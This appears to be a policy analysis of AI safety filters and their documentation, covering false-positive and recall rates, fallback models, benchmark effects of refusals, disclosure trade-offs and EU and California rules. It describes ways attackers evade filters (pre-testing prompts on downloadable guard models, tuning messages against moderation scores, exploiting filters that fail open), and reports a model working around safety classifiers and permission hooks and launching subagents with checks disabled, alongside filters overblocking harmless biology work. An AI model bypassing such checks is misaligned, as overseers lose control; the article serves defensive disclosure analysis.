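Microsoft warns of such gaps in its own text filters. Developers could check for them by translating the same harmless requests into several languages, or rewriting them in several dialects, and comparing the false-positive rates. Ordinary traffic is less suitable for this because speakers of different languages may use a model for different things. For example, if Korean users asked more biology questions than French users, they would see more fallbacks even if the filter handled both languages equally well.

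### Comparisons with other companies

These results don't show whether Fable's filters block more harmless work than other companies' filters do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives no false-positive rate. The company warned that GPT-6 Astra's extra checks would slow or stop some legitimate work, but gave no figure for how much.

Microsoft and Google would struggle to give a single meaningful false-positive rate for their cloud filters, because customers choose the settings. Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default and produce no false positives unless a deployer turns them on, but the strictest setting may produce many. A rate for each setting, measured on a described set of harmless requests, would be more useful. Without those rates, a deployer has to run the filter on a sample of its own traffic and have people check the flags.

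## What model documentation says about filters today

Deployers would rather look up a filter's error rates in the model's documentation than measure them. The table compares five sets of documents on the information deployers need most. The last two columns cover OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss and its report on gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model OpenAI built from gpt-oss. Anyone can download both models.

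| | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cards | GPT-5.6 card | Google's Gemini guides | gpt-oss card | gpt-oss-safeguard report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a filter? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the adjustable part is off by default on recent models | Left to the deployer | The model is meant to be used in one |
| What it covers | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model, frontier AI development | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content, jailbreaks | – | Whatever the deployer's policy covers |
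| Where it sits | Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter has a probe on all traffic, then a language model | On prompts and answers, with extra checks during writing for Sol and Terra | On prompts and answers | – | Deployer decides |
| What follows a flag | Fallback or a block, depending on the product | A block, with the option in some products to retry on a weaker model | A block | – | Deployer decides |
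| Recall | All or nearly all harmful cybersecurity requests in one test | Given for both subjects | Not given | – | Only as part of F1 |
| False-positive rate | A chart for defensive security work | Not given for the monitor | Not given | – | Only as part of F1 |
| Configuration tested | Stated for each evaluation | No filters in content tests, filters on in some attack tests | – | The model alone | The guard model alone |
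| Record of changes | Changelog | Changelog | Google Cloud keeps the filter fixed for each released model | – | – |

Anthropic's cards are the most informative of the five. The Fable 5.1 card is the only document with evidence on both kinds of mistake for the same filter, although that evidence covers only cybersecurity.

Readers also have to collect the facts about one filter from several places. The Fable 5 card lists the restricted subjects and what happens in each product after a flag. But Anthropic gave the share of affected sessions in its launch announcement, the rules for security work in a later blog post, and the charges for blocked requests in a guide for programmers.

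Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 gives no error rates for the filters. It describes a planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will run safety monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Even a detailed model card can be vague about which filter it describes. In September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 would have "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". By then, Anthropic had used two very different biology filters on Fable 5, the one that blocked the exam question about giraffes and its August replacement. Anthropic presumably meant the newer one, but a date or version number would have made that clear.

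### A refusal rate is not a filter's false-positive rate

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives the monitor's recall but not its false-positive rate. The closest figure in the card's account of safeguards comes from a test of harmless biology requests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of them, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI notes that this test measures only the model's own responses, so the result is not the monitor's error rate.

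A harmless request fails if either Sol refuses it or the monitor blocks it, so the two rates add up. If the monitor wrongly blocked 5% of the requests that Sol would have answered, about 6% of these harmless requests would fail. The published 1.1% is therefore a minimum for requests of this kind, and the true figure could be several times higher.

OpenAI also reports in the card that, in an early test, the safeguards caught 93.5% of important prompts that testers wrote while attempting six tasks that stand in for work on new biological threats. This recall figure, too, is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, since a filter that blocked every biology question would score 100%.

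OpenAI also reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than earlier models' safeguards. Better detection alone could explain that increase only if the earlier safeguards caught a tenth or less of what they should have. OpenAI found that Sol's safety reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, so much of the increase probably comes from blocking kinds of work that the older filters allowed, some of it harmless. OpenAI acknowledges the inconvenience and lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

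OpenAI didn't fill the gap when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

### The model tested and the product served

A developer may test several versions of one model. For Fable 5, Anthropic used at least three: a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes the model decline harmful requests, Mythos 5 without filters, and Fable 5 with them. Human testers studying biological weapons risk generally used an early helpful-only version. This makes sense for measuring dangerous abilities, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

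Customers get Fable 5 with its filters and an Opus model as a fallback. According to Anthropic's summary of the card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the filters don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

The names are easy to confuse. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections. In the card for the next version, the introduction describes Mythos 5.1 as a product that relaxes only some safeguards for approved customers, but the section on evaluations describes it as having none. A laboratory with the biology filter lifted and the cybersecurity filter still on would therefore not have the version that Anthropic tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls both versions Mythos unless the difference matters.

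OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 without its filters for prohibited content, such as harassment, to make sure that the model itself behaves acceptably. It also used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best universal jailbreak (a technique that works on many different requests) that its automated search had found. It ran this test with and without the filters, which shows how much they contribute.

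| Set-up | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, first internal tests | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so the drop from 83% to 10% came from the safeguards. The 0% result applies only to this attack, and the UK AI Security Institute found other attacks that worked.

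#### Fable 5 on science questions

Fable 5's benchmark scores can depend heavily on how outside testers treat the questions it refuses. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, gives two scores from the testing firm Vals AI on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell to 94th place when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

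Vals AI writes in its report *Claude Fable 5* that it turned on fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. The fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers work in a command-line terminal.

If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 must have answered 37.6% of all the questions correctly to account for the difference, so the filter diverted at least that many. Fable 5 correctly answered 55.6% itself, so the filter diverted at most 44.4%. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%.

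The published score of 93.18% comes from a pair of models and is close to what someone using Anthropic's apps would get. The other published score, 55.56%, is what a programmer would get from the API without turning on fallback. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science.

Averaging across benchmarks almost completely hides the effect of refusals. On the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) also used fallback when it gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index, the highest of any model at the time. Fallbacks occurred on about 8% of the index's tasks, so that score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

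#### Fable 5 on long tasks

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks. UC Berkeley's RDI centre and the RDI Foundation lead the project, and version 1.1 has 122 reference tasks from 55 sub-industries, according to Snorkel AI, which helped fund it. The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through some tasks. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done the work.

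| Agent | Tasks Fable 5 did alone | Diverted tasks | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.8% | – | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | – | – |

Fable 5 more likely did worse on the diverted tasks because of the switch to a weaker model than because the tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 passed about the same share of all the tasks as of the ones Fable 5 did alone, so the diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5 than the rest.

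However, these figures are slightly inconsistent. An overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the filter diverted about 15% of the tasks, but the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%. If 35% of the tasks had scored 17.6%, the overall rate would have been about 21%. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks or counted refusals in a way that the article doesn't describe.

A pass rate also doesn't show how much work a block wastes. LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, tested the next version of the model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on several of the company's benchmarks, most refusals came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a format for single-cell measurements. LatchBio thinks the raw data may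 have prompted the blocks, and recommends setting up a fallback model so the work isn't lost.

#### Three scores from one test

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, which means that 16 of the 23 had passed with the fallback model's help.

| How to treat the 23 tasks | Tasks passed | Score |
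|---|---:|---:|
| Accept the fallback model's help | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| Count them as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Leave them out | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

A programmer deciding whether to turn on fallback should compare the first two rows. The last row is the best estimate of what Fable 5.1 can do without help, but only on tasks that don't trigger the filter.

Anthropic has also started to publish scores for both versions. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that the company first put Fable and Mythos in one benchmark table at the Fable 5.1 launch. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which paddo attributes to the cybersecurity filter triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also reports that every successful attack in the card's tests was on the fallback model. Tests of Mythos alone would have missed those attacks,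 so a developer also has to test the fallback model.

On the Fable 5.2 product page, Anthropic compares models on 14 benchmarks and states that its own scores are with safeguards on unless marked otherwise. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, only 0.7 points below Mythos 5.2. But for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the Fable 5.2 column contains only Mythos 5.2's scores, which Anthropic clearly labels. A biotechnology company interested in the 85.1% protein design score would need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos 5.2.

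Filters can also affect which outside tests take place. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its reasoning test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic stores data for 30 days.

### A new filter under the same name

When Fable 5 returned in July after the export ban, some users thought the model itself had become worse. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, shows why in *Fable 5 is back*. It retested the model with its new cybersecurity classifier, and the score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, was 54.8%, about ten points lower than in June. The score on APEX-Agents, which covers professional services work, hardly changed.

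Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below Fable 5's June score. If Opus did as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, a ten-point drop in Fable 5's score would mean that the new classifier diverted up to half of the tasks. The share could be smaller if switching models mid-task lowers the score further. A company that chose Fable 5 because of its June score got a noticeably weaker programming agent in July, although the model's name and weights were the same.

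Customers can learn about such changes from a changelog. The June 11 entry in the Fable 5 card records the change to the safeguard on frontier AI development and lists the four resulting edits by section. One edit removed the word "further", which had implied that this safeguard was of a different kind from the others.

The current changelog entry describes the changes to the safeguard precisely, but it doesn't mention that Anthropic had planned to weaken answers without telling users, which made the initial version controversial. The entry is also easy to miss because it comes after six smaller corrections, including one about American spelling.

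The changelog ends on June 25, so it leaves out two later changes that Anthropic announced in blog posts. One is the new classifier that *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on July 1, and the other is the looser biology filter that Constantin covered in August. Both affected far more people than the change in the changelog, since that one concerned the safeguard on AI development, which Anthropic expected to affect very little traffic.

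OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also has a changelog, and OpenAI dates its additions in the text. On August 3, for example, it added tests in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tried to hijack the models with planted instructions. The dates let readers see which evidence existed at launch. Filter changes need dates too, because test results from before a change may no longer apply to the product.

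### Filters that the model's card leaves out

A model card describes the filters that the model's developer runs, but a cloud host or deployer can add more. For example, a hospital might use an OpenAI model through Azure to summarise notes from its emergency department. Azure's default filter checks for self-harm, which the monitors described in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card don't cover. If the agent stops when it reaches a description of a patient's self-inflicted injuries, Azure's filter is the most likely cause, and the hospital's engineers won't find that filter's settings in OpenAI's card.

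The hospital might add its own guard model to stop the agent from recommending treatments. Suppose the developer's filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, the host's 0.5% and the hospital's 1%. If the filters' errors are independent, about 1.6% of harmless requests will be blocked. Even a perfect model card would cover only the developer's filter, which accounts for about a sixteenth of those errors.

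The hosting platform can also change what happens after a filter flags content. Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't work on every cloud platform, so an agent that switches models on Anthropic's own platform may stop elsewhere.

A deployment may also have less protection than the documentation suggests, for example if an approved Azure customer has turned off the harm filters. A tester who wants to know what users experience therefore has to test the finished product, with the host's and deployer's settings in place.

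Documentation for downloadable models leaves even more unspecified. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other organisations will build the systems around the models. OpenAI also warns that some developers will have to add protections to match those in its own products. Two companies can therefore offer gpt-oss with different filters, or with none, and the same card applies to both.

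A guard model's card has a similar limit. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard shows how well the model applied OpenAI's test policies. Error rates will probably differ if a deployer writes a new policy or gives the model only the final answer instead of the whole exchange. The report can help a deployer choose a guard model, but it can't give the false-positive rate of the filter they build with it.

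### What audits of transparency have found

Researchers have systematically audited developers' documentation, but have not focused on filters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

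Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index, since the researchers added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Most cards also omit the filter's false-positive rate on real traffic, which fits the wider pattern of disclosing little about use after release. The total scores cover too many subjects to show how well a company documents its filters.

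*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, is more relevant to deployers because it covers finished agents. The researchers examined 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards. For the rest, a customer may find a long card for the underlying model, but it won't describe the filters the agent's builder added or how often those filters interrupt a task.

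## What should be disclosed, and what may be withheld

The case for disclosing more about filters has three premises: filters change what users receive, tests of the model alone don't show how the filtered product behaves, and deployers can't plan for errors they don't know about. None of these holds for every filter, and the exceptions help show which facts are most worth publishing.

### Testing the premises

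How much a filter affects customers depends on what they use the model for. Fable 5's launch filter blocked every school biology question in one test, while Anthropic's weapons filter flagged almost no ordinary traffic. A model card that left out the weapons filter would mislead very few customers. But customers can't know which kind of filter a model has until someone tells them how often it triggers and on which subjects.

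Tests of the model without its filters are also a better guide for some users than for others. Counting refusals as failures sharply lowered Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions but barely changed its average over several benchmarks. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a set of voluntary commitments for developers of the most capable models. It gives different safety mitigations as one example of what makes two versions of a model different. By that definition, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are different versions, so a score for Mythos 5 doesn't count as a score for Fable 5.

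Deployers can measure some errors themselves, so they can do some planning without the developer's figures. Google advises them to check how well a ready-made classifier fits their own policy and to review cases where it may be filtering too much. Such testing is cheap for a simple chatbot. If a deployer sends 3,000 harmless requests and the filter blocks none, the false-positive rate on similar requests is probably below 0.1%. At Fable 5's launch price, 3,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $30 in input.

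An agent costs far more to test. If a task takes 50 model calls averaging 100,000 input tokens each, the input costs $50 before any discount for stored text. To show that the filter interrupts fewer than 1% of harmless tasks, the deployer must run about 300 of them without a block, which would cost about $15,000. The result is no longer valid once the developer changes the filter.

Recall is even harder for a deployer to measure from outside. The deployer would have to send harmful requests, which may break the provider's usage policy and put the account at risk. A developer can run these tests safely, and once for all its customers. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for recall, errors in long tasks and notice of changes.

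### Help for people who want to evade a filter

An attacker could use a model card to learn which subjects a filter covers and where it performs badly. Anthropic made a similar argument in June for a safeguard that gave users no notice. But that argument was about notices on individual requests, which, unlike an average error rate, give an attacker feedback after every attempt.

Attackers can also learn a lot about a filter by testing it. Suppose a filter's recall is 80% and each new wording has an independent 20% chance of getting through. An attacker then has about a 59% chance of success within four attempts, whether or not the developer has published the recall figure. Publishing it could still help an attacker choose which company's model to attack, since a table that lets buyers compare filters also shows which one is weakest.

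Disclosing the name of a guard model may help an attacker more than disclosing any error rate. Anyone can download NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. An attacker who knows that a deployer uses one of them can run a copy, try thousands of prompts on it, and send only those that pass. The deployer never sees the failed attempts, so it can't use them as grounds to suspend the account. The copy predicts the deployer's filter less reliably if the attacker doesn't have the deployer's written policy, which is a good reason to keep the policy's exact wording private.

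The table weighs each kind of information.

| Information | Use to honest readers | Use to evaders | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Explains missing or weaker answers | Very little, since a block reveals it | Everyone |
| Scope | Lets users pick another model for restricted subjects | Little, since a few trial requests reveal it | Everyone |
| Position | Shows agent builders which text can stop a task | Some, if it reveals text that nobody checks | Everyone for what the filter checks, deployers for the gaps |
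| Response to a flag | Lets deployers write code for blocks and fallbacks | Some, since a notice confirms a failed attempt | Everyone |
| False-positive rate | Shows how much harmless work will fail | Almost none | Everyone |
| Recall | Shows how much protection the filter gives | Some, for choosing a target | Everyone as a minimum, auditors and regulators in detail |
| Policy text | Lets users tell a mistake from a rule | A lot, if it lists exemptions to imitate | Everyone in summary, auditors in full |
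| Exact thresholds | Needed by deployers who set them | Little without access to the scores | Deployers |
| Training data | Suggests which languages and subjects are weak | A lot, if it includes known attacks | Everyone in general terms |

A company should not publish only the false-positive rate and keep all information about recall secret, because a filter that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. Publishing a minimum recall, such as "at least 85% on each subject", would rule out such a filter without showing attackers which subject is weakest. An auditor who has seen the detailed figures can confirm the minimum.

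Users need to know enough of a filter's policy to recognise when it makes a mistake. If a filter stops a programmer from patching her own website, she should be able to find out whether the rule covers patching. An attacker could read the same rule and falsely claim to own the website, though most attackers would think of that anyway. Examples close to the boundary are more dangerous to disclose, because they show which small changes in wording would get a blocked request allowed.

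Knowing that a filter's threshold is 0.8 is of little use to an attacker who can see only whether a message was blocked or answered. It becomes useful if the attacker can also get scores for draft messages. OpenAI's free moderation classifier returns such scores, so someone attacking a product that relies on it could revise a message until its score fell below the product's threshold. Deployers of such products therefore have good reason to keep their thresholds private.

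OpenAI's document for that classifier shows how a company can describe training data without releasing any. It lists the sources as real-world data with identities removed, expert labels and artificial examples, and says the company keeps adding data based on what it sees in use. The description is too general to help an attacker much. It would be more useful to other readers if it gave the share of examples in each language.

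### Filters that change faster than documents

A company can't reissue a 300-page system card every time it retrains a classifier, and publishing outdated error rates may be worse than publishing none.

Publishing a short page for each filter, with a version number and a date, would solve most of this problem. It need not require much extra measurement, because developers already test new classifiers before release. Anthropic had figures when it announced its August and September updates, but they were percentage reductions instead of rates.

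When a developer has to change a filter within hours, for example after someone reports a serious jailbreak, it could publish the date and subject of the change immediately and add the error rates later. A deployer who reads "false-positive rate not yet measured" at least knows that the old figure no longer applies.

Google Cloud avoids the problem by not changing a model's adjustable filter after release, but deployers then have to wait until a later model for any mistakes to be fixed.

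### Error rates that can't be compared

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers had a false-positive rate about 17 times higher on a hard chemistry test than on an easier one. Two companies with identical filters could therefore publish very different rates, and ranking companies by those rates would encourage them to choose easy tests.

Companies could reduce this problem by reporting one rate on a shared set of harmless requests and another on their own traffic. The shared set would allow comparisons, and the traffic figure would show what a typical customer experiences. Companies would be tempted to train their filters on the shared set, so an independent group would have to keep some of the requests secret and replace them regularly.

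A false-positive rate is useful to a deployer who has already chosen a model, even if it can't be compared with another company's. If the rate on the same test rises from 1% to 3% after an update, the deployer can expect about three times as many wrongful blocks on that kind of work. This requires the company to describe the test and keep it the same.

### What the law requires

The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU's Code covers the most capable models, and its *Transparency Chapter* covers general-purpose models, with an exception for many open-source ones. Developers who sign the Code use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The main text in California is *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue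 above $500 million.

| Who gets the information | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the risk assessment and safety mitigations, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A report on each new model's uses and restrictions, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments from large developers |
| Regulators | A full report on each model, covering all safety mitigations and their limits, with more detail on request | Reports of critical safety incidents, plus regular summaries from large developers of the risks of using their models internally |
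| Deployers | Documentation written for them, and any further information they need, normally within 14 days of a request | No separate duty |

Neither text explicitly requires a developer to publish a filter's false-positive rate. Both focus on much larger harms than a filter blocking biology homework. SB 53, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

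Under the EU's Code, regulators can learn much more about filters than the public. The Safety and Security Chapter names the filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation. Developers who sign the Code must send the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a report explaining how their mitigations work and where they fall short. The report must also compare the model's risks when the mitigations are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. Developers can't redact the report except where national security law requires it, but in the public summary they can give a "high-level" description and leave out details that would weaken the mitigations or reveal commercial secrets.

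Deployers have the clearest claim to error rates. The Transparency Chapter requires developers to give them the additional information they need to understand a model's "capabilities and limitations" when building it into a product. A deployer could reasonably argue that this includes how often the developer's filter blocks harmless work. The developer could reply that the duty covers the model and the filter is a separate system. The chapter's wording doesn't settle the question. The chapter only encourages developers to consider giving the same information to the public.

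The public report that SB 53 requires, which can be a system card, must include "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. A filter that diverts most biology questions could count as such a restriction, though a developer might read the phrase as covering only its usage policy. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both SB 53 and the EU's Code.

California has a better rule on withholding than the EU. It lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader who sees "recall by type of attack withheld for public safety" at least learns that the company has measured that recall. The EU's Code doesn't require developers to mark what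 they leave out of the public summary.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An inflated recall figure for a bioweapons filter could break this rule. A misleading claim about how rarely the same filter blocks homework questions probably wouldn't, unless it also misled people about the risk.

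Updates to a filter may not require public notice. Under SB 53, developers have to publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but the law defines these models by their training, so a new classifier around the same weights may not count. Developers who sign the EU's Code have to update their report to the AI Office when they have reason to doubt that the model's risks are still acceptable. They have to include a changelog with a version number and date, and send the update within five business days. A new filter that only blocked more harmless work wouldn't trigger this duty.

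#### California's additions in 2026

Under SB 53, companies design their own protections and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, examines how to put this approach into practice and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach suits information that would help attackers, because a company can withhold it from the public while someone independent checks it. But SB 53 doesn't routinely require developers to send the state a filter's recall, so officials may have nothing to check.

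In September 2026 California passed two laws on independent checks. SB 813 lets the state designate organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires it to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 doesn't require a false-positive rate, an auditor checking compliance with it would not need to measure one.

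OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would set separate standards while national and international ones were still developing. This concern is fair for filters too, since a developer that had to run a different test for each state would produce error rates that nobody could compare.

California's rules for companion chatbots come closer to requiring disclosure about a filter. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires operators to publish details of how they prevent content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and a state office will publish the data. This count resembles a filter's number of flags, but the report may include only the items listed in the law, and the number of conversations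 isn't one of them. Readers therefore won't be able to calculate a flag rate or an error rate from the report alone.

SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, adds independent audits of how companion chatbots protect children and requires operators to document a risk assessment. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) point out in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state requires either. The existing definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service.

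In November, Newsom's administration recommended going further by having the state set baseline safety standards itself, requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention false positives, but independent testers could measure them with little extra work because they would already be running the filter on labelled requests to find out what it misses.

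### Dividing the work between developer, host and deployer

Suppose a kitchenware retailer builds a customer-service agent on a model rented through a cloud host. The model's developer filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the host filters for violence and hate, and the retailer adds its own guard model. A customer writes that a pressure cooker exploded and the lid hit his arm, and one of the filters blocks the message.

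Whoever can change a filter is best placed to document it. The developer should document its own filters, including their error rates and what happens when they flag something. The host should do the same for the filters it adds and list which of the developer's features, such as automatic fallback, don't work on its platform. The retailer should describe its guard model and any host settings it has changed.

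Only the retailer can measure how often the whole product fails, because only it has all three filters running on its customers' messages. But it can't fix a wrongful block unless it knows which filter caused it, so the developer and host need to name the filter in the data they return with each block. The retailer can then adjust its own guard model, change a setting on the host's platform or report the mistake to the developer.

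SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, so a retailer or host that has never trained one has no duties under it. The Transparency Chapter gives the retailer a way to ask the developer for information but doesn't require anyone to publish an error rate for the finished agent.

### When the filter itself is unavailable

When a filter crashes, loses its connection or takes too long to respond, the application can either continue without it (failing open) or stop until the filter works again (failing closed). Azure's filters fail open, while OpenAI advises developers of security-testing agents to make their reviews fail closed.

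Short outages matter more for agents than for chatbots. A filter that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If an agent runs 42 checks in a task and outages affect checks at random, the filter will be down for at least one check in about 4% of tasks. The true share will usually be lower, because one long outage affects many checks in the same few tasks.

Whether an agent should keep working while its filter is down depends on what it is about to do. The kitchenware retailer could safely let its agent report a delivery date without a filter, especially if the text comes from a fixed template. It should be more careful with refunds and emails, which it may not be able to reverse. A sensible compromise is to let the agent keep looking up information during an outage but hold any action that changes something.

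The application's code has to enforce the pause, because an agent may try to get past a check that isn't working. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or "broken permission hooks", which are checks that decide whether an action may go ahead. Together with cases where the model started subagents with their permission checks turned off, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task, as a customer-service agent would be during an outage.

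Deployers need to know if a filter fails open so they can add a second check. Publishing this more widely carries some risk, because an attacker who knows that a slow filter lets requests through has a reason to look for text that slows it down. A company whose filter fails closed can publish that with little risk.

### A worked entry for a customer-service agent

The table shows what the kitchenware retailer could publish about its own guard model. The retailer, the filter and all the figures are invented. The last column names the published text that supports each field, and "inference" marks anything that follows only from the arguments above. Of these texts, only California's law on customer-service chatbots, *AB 1609* (2026), would bind the retailer. The others serve as models.

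| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Store Assistant Filter 3.2 | OpenAI's moderation document |
| Categories | Hate, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm, in text only | OpenAI's moderation document, which lists the types of input for each category |
| Severity setting | Blocks medium and high severity. At the low setting, the filter stopped too many reports of faulty products | Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend giving the threshold and the reason |
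| Positions | The customer's message and the agent's finished answer | Inference |
| Response to a flag | A message that names the category and offers a member of staff. Self-harm flags also bring up a crisis line | Google for planning what to show, inference for the rest |
| Recall | 176 of 200 harmful exchanges written by testers (88%) | Mitchell and colleagues for error rates, inference for the counts |
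| False-positive rate | 12 of 4,000 harmless exchanges from October 2026 (0.3%), which interrupted 9 of 800 conversations (1.1%) | Mitchell and colleagues for error rates, inference for the counts |
| Known weak areas | Flags 30 of 500 harmless reports of injuries or dangerous faults (6%). Not yet tested in Spanish | EU Code, which requires developers to report the limits of their mitigations |
| If the filter fails | After two seconds without a verdict, the agent holds refunds and emails and offers a member of staff | Inference |
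| Appeal route | Typing "agent" at any time reaches a person. Staff review disputed flags within two working days | AB 1609 for reaching a person, inference for the review |
| Last change | November 16, 2026: violence setting changed from low to medium, all tests repeated | EU Code, which requires a dated changelog |

The retailer leaves out the name of the downloadable model behind its filter, the full policy and the 24 harmful exchanges that got through. It keeps these in a private version for auditors.

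The 6% for injury reports is the most important figure in the entry. Few messages report injuries, but one of them may be the first sign that the retailer has to recall a pressure cooker. The retailer could send every flagged message that mentions a product fault to its safety team.

AB 1609 requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. They must also make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The law doesn't mention filters, but a violence filter could easily block a request such as "get me a human before I smash this dishwasher". Businesses should check for such requests before the filter runs, or put a button for reaching a person outside the chat.

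The law excuses a business that can't comply because of an IT outage, but a broken filter would be a weak excuse if the retailer's staff and phone lines were still working.

The published figures also help the retailer plan. If customers have 50,000 harmless exchanges with the agent each day, a rate of 0.3% means about 150 wrongful blocks. The test found only 12 mistakes, so the true number could be from about 80 to 260. If there are 150 blocks and a third of them lead to an eight-minute conversation with a person, the retailer needs nearly seven more hours of staff time a day.
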